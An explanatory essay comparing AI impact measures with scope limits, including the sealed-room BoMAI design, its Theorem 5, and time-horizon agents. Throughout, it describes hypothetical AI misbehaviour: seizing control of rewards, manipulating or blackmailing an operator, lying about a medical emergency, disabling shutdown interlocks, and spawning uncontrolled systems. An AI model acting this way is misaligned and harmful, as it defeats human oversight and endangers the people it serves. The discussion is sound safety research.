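# Limits on domain, actions and time horizon as a substitute for AI impact measures

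## Impact limits and the case for limiting scope instead

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI system changes the world, compared with a baseline such as the system never having run. A designer subtracts the score from the system's reward so that the system favors plans with small effects. A scope limit is simpler. It restricts the system's subject matter, its surroundings, the actions it can take or how far ahead it plans, without scoring outcomes. Both are ways to limit the damage when a capable system has a badly written goal.

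It is easy to specify an AI's goal badly. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three goals that look harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in one account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these roughly as its designers intend. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and eliminate the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add conditions (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce anyone's freedom), but the list has to grow with the system's power, and a designer who forgets a condition may find out too late.

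"Change as little as possible" looks much shorter than a list of everything people care about. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described work on such limits as "minimalistic value alignment" in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). The agent may not do exactly what people want, but it should at least avoid turning everything into paperclips. Such a limit could also help designers who do try to specify human values. The first use listed in *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* is as a hedge, a term that pulls the system back from extreme solutions in case the specification contains mistakes.

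### Penalising the difference an AI makes

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put a ceiling on u, at a level the agent can get close to without much difficulty, and none on R. No gain on the task can then pay for an unlimited amount of disruption.

Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the start signal through a wire with a noisy section, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The agent estimates the probabilities of various futures given X and given ¬X, and R is some measure of the distance between the two sets of estimates.

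Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be hopeless, since they differ in that sense from the first instant. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a very long list of variables, millions or billions of them, and treat two worlds as the same if they agree on the whole list. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w stands for the values on the list in world w, one candidate penalty is

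R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

which is the largest shift that the AI's presence makes in the probability of any one state of the list. Nobody has to measure the variables; the agent only has to estimate them. The hope is that no route to great power leaves billions of unrelated quantities where they would otherwise have been.

Working with probabilities also handles some accidental effects correctly. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and he votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the estimated probabilities hardly change and R stays low, as it should.

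Taken literally, the formula could miss a disaster whose details stayed unpredictable. A list of billions of variables has so many possible states that each one has a minute probability with or without the AI, and such a disaster would barely change any of those probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that softer versions might work, and they also offer quite different definitions. One measures how much of the record of the future an ideal observer would need before becoming confident, at odds of ten to one, about whether the AI had run. Another takes a large set of utility functions and checks that knowing X makes little expected difference to any of them. In a footnote they sensibly suggest choosing that set to cover more or less everything humans may really care about, which brings human values back into the definition.

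### Why the difference needs weights

In the standard test for an impact measure, a robot has to cross a room and should go around a vase that stands in its direct path. The survey *test cases for impact regularisation methods* traces the example to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and remarks that almost anything proposed as an impact measure passes.

A harder test places a sealed vial of a dangerous pathogen next to the vase. If the robot knocks over the vase, it leaves broken ceramic, spilled water and displaced flowers. If it knocks over the vial, it leaves broken glass, a little spilled fluid and some particles in the air. A measure that counts changed variables gives the two accidents about the same score in the first minute, and may even score the broken vase as the larger impact.

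Waiting longer only seems to fix this. An epidemic ends up changing far more than a broken vase does, but over a long enough period every action changes everything. In *Safe impact measure*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and that every sneeze has a slight gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies. In a detailed enough physical model, counting affected particles therefore gives every action the same enormous score. Adding up how far the particles move doesn't help either, because chaotic processes such as the weather amplify a sneeze into large movements everywhere. An equal penalty on every action doesn't change how the actions rank, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. A system with a crude model of the world might look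 careful throughout its tests, then lose the constraint once its model improved.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only the changes that someone could forecast. This distinguishes a released pathogen from a broken vase, because a forecaster who knew about the pathogen would expect hospital admissions and share prices to change, but would not expect that from the vase. However, the measure cannot distinguish the pathogen from a vaccine, which may change the same variables just as much in the opposite direction.

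Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. The AI has an incentive to pick the reaction with the least waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a high penalty shuts the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat a more extreme example. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, and that the planets' orbits will deviate within a billion years as a result. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would count as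 a far smaller impact than that deviation.

So the measure needs weights. Most later proposals fit a common form that shows where they go:

d = Σ wᵢ · f( Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(now) )

Each Vᵢ is the value of a situation by some yardstick i, wᵢ is the weight of that yardstick, and f determines how a difference counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) sets out relative reachability, which has one yardstick for every possible state of the environment, namely how readily the agent can still reach that state. Only losses count. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it incurs a large penalty. All states carry the same weight, but this weighting isn't neutral, because the number of states with an intact vase depends on how finely the designer chose to describe vases. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list isn't neutral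 either, because a variable that nobody thought to include has a weight of zero.

The baseline involves similar choices. In one of Krakovna's test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop the person eating the sushi, because eating it changes that state. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, that reason disappears, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back after collecting the reward, because this brings the world closer to the baseline. A third baseline, in which the agent does nothing from this moment on, removes every incentive to undo things. Lindner and colleagues object that some undoing is welcome, such as shutting the front door after going out to the shops, and that a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing.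 To distinguish welcome from unwelcome undoing, the designer has to specify which consequences the task was meant to produce.

The designer must still choose μ, the weight on the penalty. The natural procedure is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might reduce μ a million times while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach the dangerous one on the next step. There may also be no safe range, because the news that the AI had done anything could alter economic policy or the future of AI research. In that case, the AI could only do nothing or have a large impact.

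### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has generalized from difficulties like these to argue that it is hard to make an impact measure objective, safe and useful all at once. An objective measure uses no information about human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the system do worthwhile work. Two of these properties are easy to combine. A penalty that forbids everything except inaction is objective and safe, and a penalty of zero is objective and useful. A penalty built on a full account of human values could be safe and useful, but a designer with such an account would hardly need the penalty.

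Shah expects all three together to be very hard to get, because how big a change is and how much it matters are different things. He gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, the same program would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no information about what people value would have little basis for allowing AlphaGo in one world and forbidding it in the other. Shah presents this as a challenge that any particular proposal should be able to answer, not as a proof.

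One answer is that a measure need not distinguish good changes from bad ones if every catastrophe has some feature that ordinary useful work lacks. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible. "Impact on everything people care about" is a complicated quantity, but a much simpler one, roughly "impact on everything", might serve as an upper bound for it. In support, he says it is easy to imagine that if aliens with quite different minds set out to build a safe impact measure, humans would regard the result as safe too. This is somewhat plausible for extinction but less so for the chemical plant, because gas that is toxic to humans might be harmless to the aliens.

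Alexander Turner proposes measuring impact by the change in what an agent is able to achieve. In attainable utility preservation, which he developed with colleagues, the yardsticks Vᵢ are a collection of goals, and the penalty grows with any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue them. Seizing the power grid would help with nearly any goal, so it incurs a large penalty whichever goals are chosen. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* defends this approach over comparing states of the world, on the grounds that people notice side effects when these change what they themselves can attain. This is the best available reply to Shah, because it targets catastrophes that come from an AI gaining power rather than minor side effects such as broken vases. Its known weakness is that the penalty tracks the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get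 around a penalty on gaining ability by building a second system that it does not control, whose abilities grow while its own stay the same.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed with Shah that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of values, but she doubted that this matters much. Designers can put information about human preferences into the weights, or into the way the measure describes the world. She granted that this might be no easier than teaching a system human values in general, but she thought a separate low-impact term would make the reward easier for people to interpret. If she is right, the impact measures that scope limits would replace already contain some value judgements, so a scope limit could be an improvement without being free of them.

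### From scoring effects to drawing boundaries

Armstrong and Levinstein themselves rely on boundaries when they want useful work from a heavily penalised AI. Their simplest method exempts the AI's output message from the penalty, R, by comparing the two worlds on the assumption that the same message went out in both. This blocks other routes of influence but lets the message have any effect, which they say can still be very dangerous. Another scheme uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an incoming asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each minimises its impact on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. The scheme works only while each AI does nothing but output a number. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the AIs are robots that can walk about and see each other running, their behaviour becomes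 undefined, so the penalty depends on tight limits on what the two can do and observe.

A scope limit restricts an AI system directly instead of penalizing its impact. Designers can limit the subject matter, as with a program that has learned only about chess openings. They can restrict the system's surroundings by running a coding agent in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects) with no network connection. They can reduce the action space, the set of actions a system is able or permitted to take, so that an email assistant can draft messages but has no command for sending them. Or they can shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead for which an agent counts the results of its actions, so that a delivery planner might count only results before midnight. Some designs combine several of these limits, such as an agent that works in a sealed room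 and receives no reward for what happens after it leaves. None of them requires a formula that ranks a vase against a vial. But someone still has to decide whether the vial is in the room, and critics argue that human values enter through such decisions.

These restrictions work in two ways. An effect limit, such as the missing network connection or the missing send command, restricts what the system can change. An incentive limit restricts what the system has reason to change, even if it is able to change more. For example, the delivery planner can still wreck tomorrow's round by leaving the vans in the wrong depots tonight, but it has nothing to gain from doing so.

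A small causal diagram makes the difference exact. Picture three boxes in a row. The first is the choice a fitness app makes about which reminder to send, the second is the user's mood, and the third is the app's score, which is the number of minutes the user exercises that day. One arrow runs from the reminder to the mood and another from the mood to the score. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. The app has one over the user's mood: if it could set the mood at will, it would choose whichever mood gets people running, and that might be guilt. (Lindner and colleagues suggest diagrams of this family, known as causal influence diagrams, as a framework for working out which effects are consequences of a task.)

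An effect limit removes the first arrow, for example by fixing one neutral wording for every reminder, provided that wording does not affect users' moods. The app still has a control incentive but cannot act on it. An incentive limit removes the second arrow, for example by scoring the app on whether its reminders arrive on time, which the user's mood does not influence. The app can still worsen someone's mood, but doing so does not raise its score.

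The two kinds of limit therefore fail differently. An effect limit fails when an effect crosses the boundary, as when somebody reads the assistant's draft and sends it. Because the control incentive remains, a capable system has reason to use any route that the designer overlooked. An incentive limit removes that reason but gives the system no reason to be careful. If leaving the vans wherever they finish saves ten minutes today, the planner will leave them there, and the resulting muddle tomorrow is a side effect that an impact measure would have penalised. An incentive limit that training has to instil also depends on that training having worked, whereas an unplugged network cable does not. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* makes the same point about impact penalties, arguing that adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, does little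 if the worry is that the trained model is not aligned with that loss.

The case for scope limits can be made as a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that scope limits bound impact without any value judgements. To establish this, someone would have to draw a boundary without any view about which effects matter, and the boundary would have to hold. The weak claim is that scope limits need fewer or easier value judgements than an impact measure does. This comparison is rough because nobody has a unit for counting value judgements, but choosing which room a robot works in looks easier than weighting a billion variables. The weak claim, rather than the strong one, addresses Krakovna's position on its own terms.

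Testing either claim on a real system or proposal starts with identifying the boundary and whether it limits effects or incentives. The next step is to apply the two objections by asking where effects cross the boundary and what judgement went into setting it. Shah's demand for usefulness applies to a confined system as much as to a penalised one, so the test also has to establish what worthwhile work the boundary rules out.

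## An agent in a sealed room

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied oracles because controlling superintelligent systems in general had proved harder than expected, and they found considerable challenges even in this narrow case. Restricting a system to answering questions limits its effects but leaves in place any reasons it had for wanting influence. Suppose an oracle earns a point each time its questioner marks an answer as good. It could earn far more by taking over the marking, and a well-chosen answer might persuade somebody to help it do so.

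Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the agent's reason to seek outside power as well. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), combines a sandbox, a single text channel and a short horizon. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the agent eventually has no use for power outside its room. By contrast, they argue that AIXI, Hutter's earlier idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about the world, would end up seeking power over people to control its own reward.

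### The room and the four-step argument

A computer and a human operator are in a room with one door. At each step, the agent prints a string of limited length on a screen, and the operator types back a string of limited length and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps and has a time limit. To leave, the operator presses a button. Before the door opens, the computer finishes the episode by recording an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each remaining step. If the operator gives a reward of 0.8 at each of the first six steps of a ten-step episode and then leaves, the agent's total reward is 4.8. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

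No information is supposed to get out while the door is closed, and an appendix to the paper sketches a building that might achieve this. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a layer of concrete, a second near-vacuum and more concrete inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. He types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's. They check whether sound, light, matter or gravitational waves could carry a message out. In principle the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person blocks only about one every few years. They say a nation or a large company could afford the building.

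The argument that this arrangement makes the agent unambitious has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and his leaving ends the episode.
3. By that time the computer has already recorded all the rewards for the episode.
4. So no change to the outside world can help the agent get more of the reward it is maximising.

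In a causal diagram, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it counts, so the agent has no control incentive over the outside world. This is an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek power because power helps it achieve that goal.

The argument depends on both the walls and the short horizon. If the agent counted rewards from later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something tonight that would increase tomorrow's rewards. If the room had an internet connection, even an agent that cared only about the next hour might spend part of that hour seizing control of the reward. Unusually for a sandbox, the walls serve to delay outside effects for an hour or so, until they are too late to be worth anything to the agent.

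### A reward that could change later

Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI could learn the wrong thing about its situation. The agent keeps a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the text and rewards it will receive in response to its actions. Each model starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicts. At the start of an episode, the agent uses the single most probable model to find the plan with the highest expected reward for that episode.

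Suppose one such model defines the reward as the number that the operator types, and another defines it as the number that the computer has stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been equal, so no past observation favors either model. But the models lead to different plans. An agent using the memory-cell model might see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting some process after he leaves the room, if that process would eventually put a higher number in the cell. The agent would again have a reason to influence the outside world, even though the walls had not failed and the causal diagram had not changed.

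The paper's informal lesson is that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee good behavior from an agent placed in the situation it describes, because the agent must also believe the diagram. When Michael Cohen, the lead author, posted a draft for criticism in a forum thread, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), one commenter raised the converse, wondering whether the box needed to work at all if the agent believed it did.

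Evidence cannot separate two models that always agree about what happens, so the designers have to favor the harmless one from the outset. They do this by charging for memory. Each world-model runs on an idealised computer with two work tapes, one unlimited and one with only ℓ cells. During an episode the program cannot move along the unlimited tape, so any working it needs in order to predict the next reward has to fit on the short one. Between episodes the unlimited tape becomes available, but the program cannot output any rewards. The prior weight of a model is then

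w ∝ β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. (The weight also depends on which program it is, but this part doesn't affect the argument.) With β = 0.5, a model that needs twenty extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. With β = 0.01 the factor is 10⁻⁴⁰.

A model in which the reward is whatever the operator types only has to simulate the room during the episode. It can compute the rest of the world later, on the unlimited tape. To predict the reward for an action, the memory-cell model has to compute during the episode what the operator will do after leaving and whether this will alter the cell, and it has to store all of that on the short tape. It should therefore need a larger ℓ and start with a much lower weight.

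### What Theorem 5 proves

The step from "should need more memory" to "does need more memory" is what the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any world-model that predicts the agent's actual experience accurately enough but is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model of the world does. A world-model is benign if its reward output matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the actions of the current episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, unlike the number in the memory cell next week.

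Theorem 5 then follows quickly. An earlier result of Hutter's implies that the agent's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about the experience the agent actually has. A lemma shows that, with β small enough, the chosen model will very probably end up using no more memory than the true one. If an accurate model that was not benign kept being chosen, it would have to use more memory than the true model and also no more than the true model, which is impossible. So, in symbols,

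lim (β → 0) P[ from some episode onwards, every chosen model is benign ] = 1

If the assumptions hold, a designer can make β small enough to be 99.9% confident that the agent will eventually become unambitious and stay that way.

The theorem gives no number for "eventually" and doesn't cover what the agent does before then. Cohen and colleagues expect the early period to be safe too. They argue that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about an outside world it never sees to form elaborate plans there. They describe this reasoning as hand-waving.

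A small β also has a price, which shows up in a different theorem. A second person, the human mentor, sometimes takes over and chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. (The obvious alternative is for the agent to explore by itself. In the forum thread Cohen rejected the more sophisticated ways of doing this, because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone just to check that this wasn't a cheat code.) If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor controls episode i, the paper proves that

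expected Σ pᵢ² ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(mentor) · w(world) )

Here η is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks for help, Ent(w) measures the uncertainty in the prior, and the denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and of the true world-model. The sum is finite, so the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero, and in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But lowering β to make the penalty stricter also lowers the weight of the true world-model, because that model uses some memory. This weakens the guarantee about how much mentoring the agent will need.

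The argument depends mainly on the Space Requirements Assumption, which has little evidence behind it. An appendix looks at ten small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and making a simulated robot walk, from a public leaderboard called OpenAI Gym. For each task, it takes the most economical neural network among the above-average entries and compares the width of its widest hidden layer, a stand-in for memory, with the number of variables that describe the task. Networks for tasks with two to four variables were between 8 and 24 units wide, while the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. Memory therefore rises with task size, but it also differs fourfold between two tasks of the same size. Some of the entries, such as the one for the pendulum, also learn which actions earn high reward without building a model of the task, whereas the assumption is about models. The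 relevant comparison is between one environment and a larger one that wholly contains it, as the world contains the room. Cohen and colleagues found no such data and say they do not claim to settle the matter.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep the theorem and repair the prior. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on a tape, and doubling the number of states is worth one more cell of memory. Under the earlier formula, nothing explicitly stopped a model from hiding its picture of the outside world there. The new prior charges for both:

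w ∝ β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / ( S² · N )

where S is the number of states and N is the number of programs with that many states. The same version moves the leaderboard comparison into the main text without adding to it, and remarks that a model which is not benign may correspond to nothing recognisable in the world. The assumption has to cover those models as well as the memory-cell kind.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives, to be sure that its collection of world-models includes the true one, and then search every possible sequence of actions. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a simple exhaustive method for playing board games that long predates DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. They hope that a practical general agent could one day use the sealed room, the short episodes and the memory penalty, "with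 proper analysis and justification". The theorem would not automatically apply to such an agent, because it relies on exact planning and on a prior that no practical system computes.

### Is a result about the limit worth having?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the thread that the draft didn't need to treat memory specially. Each time the agent acts on a mistaken belief about tampering, the mistaken model makes a false prediction and loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times, so after some episode the agent stops acting on such beliefs, whatever its prior.

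Cohen replied that such a proof would depend on the agent trying dangerous plans and learning that they aren't worthwhile. He wanted a proof that the agent's predictions about dangerous plans become harmless without anyone testing those plans. This seems the right standard for a safety result, since even one attempt to take over the world may be too many. But Christiano doubted that the memory device met it. He thought many other things resemble a memory cell closely enough to cause the same trouble, and that the theorem rules them out only by the same appeal to the limit. They were discussing an earlier prior and an earlier room, which included an "amnesia antechamber" that the published design drops. If the Space Requirements Assumption is true, the published prior partly addresses Christiano's objection, because it covers a much wider class of bad models.

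Another worry in the thread was that a short program might simulate a universe whose intelligent inhabitants predict BoMAI's observations correctly to gain its trust, and then steer it. Cohen gave the largest of his comment prizes, $120, to the AI safety writer Wei Dai for an argument of this type. After Christiano pressed a related point, Cohen estimated that such models had about a one in five chance of dominating a proposed version of the agent at some stage, and he called that chance very high. The new prior changes the calculation, but a theorem about behavior in the limit does not rule out a bad early period.

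### The operator as a route out

Suppose that every assumption holds and the agent has already become unambitious. An operator asks it for a cheap way to kill a crop pest, and it proposes a modified fungus. The operator finds the proposal convincing, gives it the maximum reward, leaves the room and has the fungus made. If the fungus later destroys wild grasses across a continent, the reward for that episode doesn't change, so the agent had no reason either to cause the destruction or to prevent it.

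BoMAI's design therefore limits its incentive to affect the outside world but does not bound its effects there. The room contains information only until the door opens and the operator leaves with whatever he has read. Limiting the length of each message helps little, because a few thousand characters can hold a recipe, a contract or a working program. Armstrong and Levinstein's exempted output message had the same weakness.

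Better walls can't close this route without making the system useless. Cohen accepted in the thread that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens in the box, because those side effects are the only reason to have the box. His defence is that they are accidental. An agent that is indifferent to the outside world doesn't search for ways to change it, and Cohen expects by default that surprising things don't happen without optimisation behind them. This is a good argument against the takeover scenarios that motivated the paper, but a much weaker one against the fungus, since ordinary technology has often done great damage that nobody intended.

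In Dai's subtler version of the objection, the agent does optimise one thing that later leaves the room, the operator's state of mind. It has a strong incentive to persuade him of a worldview in which it deserves top marks, or to give him answers that feel extremely insightful and make him want more. The operator might then want to share these ideas with everyone he knows. The agent would not have designed them to spread, but ideas persuasive enough to win over a careful operator might spread anyway, and Dai feared that very persuasive bad ideas could permanently reduce what humanity achieves. Dai put the probability that hypnosis or something like it would be the agent's best strategy above 90%, if the episodes and answers were long enough.

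Cohen granted that the operator might become devoted to the agent but doubted that this would be catastrophic, because most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world and the agent gains nothing by teaching them how. As a comparison, he said that Christianity was neither virulent nor harmful enough to count as the kind of disaster Dai had in mind. He also suggested dividing the room in half, so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. Dai replied that blocking one form of manipulation after another, and restarting each time, raises the chance of eventually meeting a catastrophic form.

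Neither of them had evidence about how a superhuman persuader would affect an operator. But the exchange establishes that the operator is inside the boundary and that the theorem does not affect the agent's incentive to influence him. Cohen and colleagues say that any power BoMAI seeks is confined to the box, and that includes power over the operator. Dai also objected that "benign", the draft's word for the agent, was too strong for a system that would hack its operator's mind if it could. Cohen changed the title to "unambitious", though the paper still uses "benign" for world-models.

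Cohen and colleagues discuss blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the threat off because it doesn't care about the outside world. They offer two reassurances. First, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. Second, a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available. The first reassurance requires the operator to recognise the threat and keep his nerve, so it doesn't help if he is carrying out the agent's plan without knowing it, a possibility mentioned in the same passage.

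### Convincing answers and correct ones

The operator can only reward what he can see from inside the room. If he asks for a solution to a problem, the agent has an incentive to make it convincing, but to make it correct only to the extent that he can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues call this a failure but not a dangerous one, and they argue that it leaves people free to tinker. A team that finds a fault in one proposal can ask for another, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. The team should learn from each round and become harder to fool.

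Whether a wrong answer is dangerous depends on what people do with it. A faulty proof wastes a month of a mathematician's time, but a faulty treatment protocol that is convincing enough to pass review reaches patients before anybody discovers the fault. The paper offers reassurance about existential danger, and an agent that deceives its operator but wants nothing outside the room is plainly less dangerous than one that wants to control the world. But an impact measure was also supposed to limit large accidental harms, and tinkering deals with these only if people first test each answer on a small scale.

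Dai had a different objection to the procedure, which was that the argument against a proposal is also optimised to sound good. The team would therefore need an argument against that argument, and so on through a tree of replies that grows exponentially. Cohen conceded the point, but still expected that an operator with enough practice would dismiss bad reasoning more readily than good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then become the agent's easiest way to convince the operator.

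The agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step once the person leaves the room, which can give it an incentive to lie to keep him there. In an example from the thread, someone describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if he does, the agent would get more reward by answering no, because a yes would send him out of the door. Cohen replied that the agent will do any task that a person can reward it for without leaving. That excludes tasks whose success can only be judged outside, such as running a clinical trial or managing a farm, but leaves advice, arguments, designs and research proposals. Cohen planned to send in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, have her test it outside, and send her back with what she had learned.

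Christiano thought this might not be enough to matter. In his view, someone who relies on answers that merely look good will "quickly be left behind" in a world where other people have less restricted AI advisers. If he is right, BoMAI is not useful enough, and a confined adviser protects nobody if its competitors are unconfined and more useful. But cancer research proposals from a system that reasons far better than any human would be very valuable, even if half of them failed.

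The 2021 version adds two variants meant to produce correct answers. One puts a debate in the room, following a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two agents argue about a yes-or-no question. One earns reward if the operator decides yes and the other if he decides no, and both lose if the door opens early. Without the room, either debater would have a reason to seize power and settle the question in its own favor. The hope is that false arguments rarely survive an intelligent opponent. In the thread, Dai had already described a possible failure. A losing debater can claim that its opponent is manipulating the judge and demand that the judge stop reading at once. The judge can't check the claim without reading on. Cohen suggested giving a debater who made this demand only a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that manipulation would then win three times out of four even when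 the opponent exposed it. The two agreed that the scheme works only if manipulation is easier to expose than to carry out, and neither had an argument that it is.

The other variant replaces approval with forecasting. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible future event and states a probability p that it will happen. The agent scores log p if the event happens and log (1 − p) if it doesn't, so it does best by giving the operator information that improves his forecast. This score depends on events outside the room. To keep this from undermining the design, Cohen and colleagues have the agent predict the record of outcomes as if its own actions could not change it, so it has no incentive to rig the record. They still seal the room, because otherwise the agent would have an incentive to take power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. They give no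 safety theorem for this variant.

### Where the operator's judgement comes in

The boundary itself requires almost no value judgments. Designers can lock a door, total the rewards when it opens and penalize a world-model for using memory without deciding whether a vase matters more than a vial. The proof would be the same whatever they valued. If the strong claim were only about removing an agent's reasons to seek outside power, BoMAI would be good evidence for it, at least in theory.

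But the strong claim is about impact, and here the operator brings values back in. He decides what each answer is worth, and those decisions define the agent's entire goal. With an automatic scorer, someone still has to make that judgement earlier. Cohen imagined replacing the operator with a machine that reads the agent's text as a recipe for a protein, makes the protein and rewards some measured property, but somebody would have to choose the property. He noted that the walls would need to be re-examined in this example. Cohen and colleagues say outright that the human in the room is not a safety measure. He is there because some tasks, such as writing a good argument, have no automatic score.

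The operator also has to decide what to do with an answer, and the reward doesn't help him with that. He may give the fungus full marks for answering his question, but he should then ask what else it would kill before anyone makes it. This supports the weak claim, because answering that question for one proposal at a time, with experts and field trials available, is easier than building the answer into an impact measure in advance. However, the agent has just spent an episode trying to win the approval of the expert who reads the proposal.

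## An agent with a one-day deadline

BoMAI needs both a sealed room and short episodes, but a simpler proposal keeps only the time limit. Suppose someone gives a very capable agent the goal of maximising the money in a particular bank account until one day from now, and then maximising the probability that it shuts itself down. Several satellites or deep-space probes have to agree on when the day is over, so the agent can't gain time by altering a clock.

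A one-day deadline is meant to limit the damage a badly written goal can do. An agent that expects to run for years has reasons to acquire new abilities and to stop people switching it off, because both would help it later. An agent with only one day has much less to gain from either. It might still deceive its owner or hide copies of itself, but after the deadline the deception would serve no purpose and the copies would have nothing left to pursue.

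### Three kinds of time limit

"One day" can describe three different designs. With a hard stop, the agent stops acting at time T but still values results that arrive later. With a fixed deadline, it values only results up to T. With a rolling horizon, it always looks N steps ahead, so the end of its horizon keeps moving. Suppose it is 6 pm, T is midnight, and N steps take 24 hours. Someone offers each agent a profitable investment that costs money now. In the table, rₜ is the reward at step t.

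| Time limit | What the agent adds up at step t | Investment pays out at 4 am | Investment pays out next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … without end | accepts | accepts |
| Fixed deadline | rₜ + … + r_T | declines | declines |
| Rolling horizon | rₜ + … + rₜ₊N | accepts | declines |

The hard stop is an effect limit, and the other two are incentive limits. The agent with a rolling horizon always has another 24 hours ahead of it, so it may have a reason to prevent a shutdown during that time.

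Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent with a rolling short time horizon, which acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. He claims three benefits. The agent never puts effort into new capabilities that would take more than N steps to become useful, which makes it easier for overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Its designers can be wrong about the desirability of events in the far future without immediate danger. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness, for example by giving up ground now for an advantage that arrives after step N. As with the delivery planner, overseers still have to look for long-term side effects.

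Holtman's version of the hard stop is an interlock that halts the agent after T_max steps, in case its human overseers can no longer press the stop button. An ordinary agent that foresaw this would have a reason to disable the interlock, because it would otherwise lose all later reward. Holtman avoids this problem by giving the agent an inaccurate planning model that leaves out the interlock. The agent therefore expects to keep acting after T_max and sees no direct benefit in preventing the stop. But because it plans as if it will run forever, the interlock may halt it halfway through a job that is safe only when finished, such as moving a hospital's records to a new system.

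Removing the direct incentive can still leave indirect ones. Holtman imagines a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening people until they help. The threat works better if nobody can reach the stop button, so the agent has an indirect reason to block access to it. The agent might also damage an interlock by accident, because its model is wrong or it tries a random action to learn. Holtman says no technique provably reduces these risks to zero and recommends several redundant safeguards.

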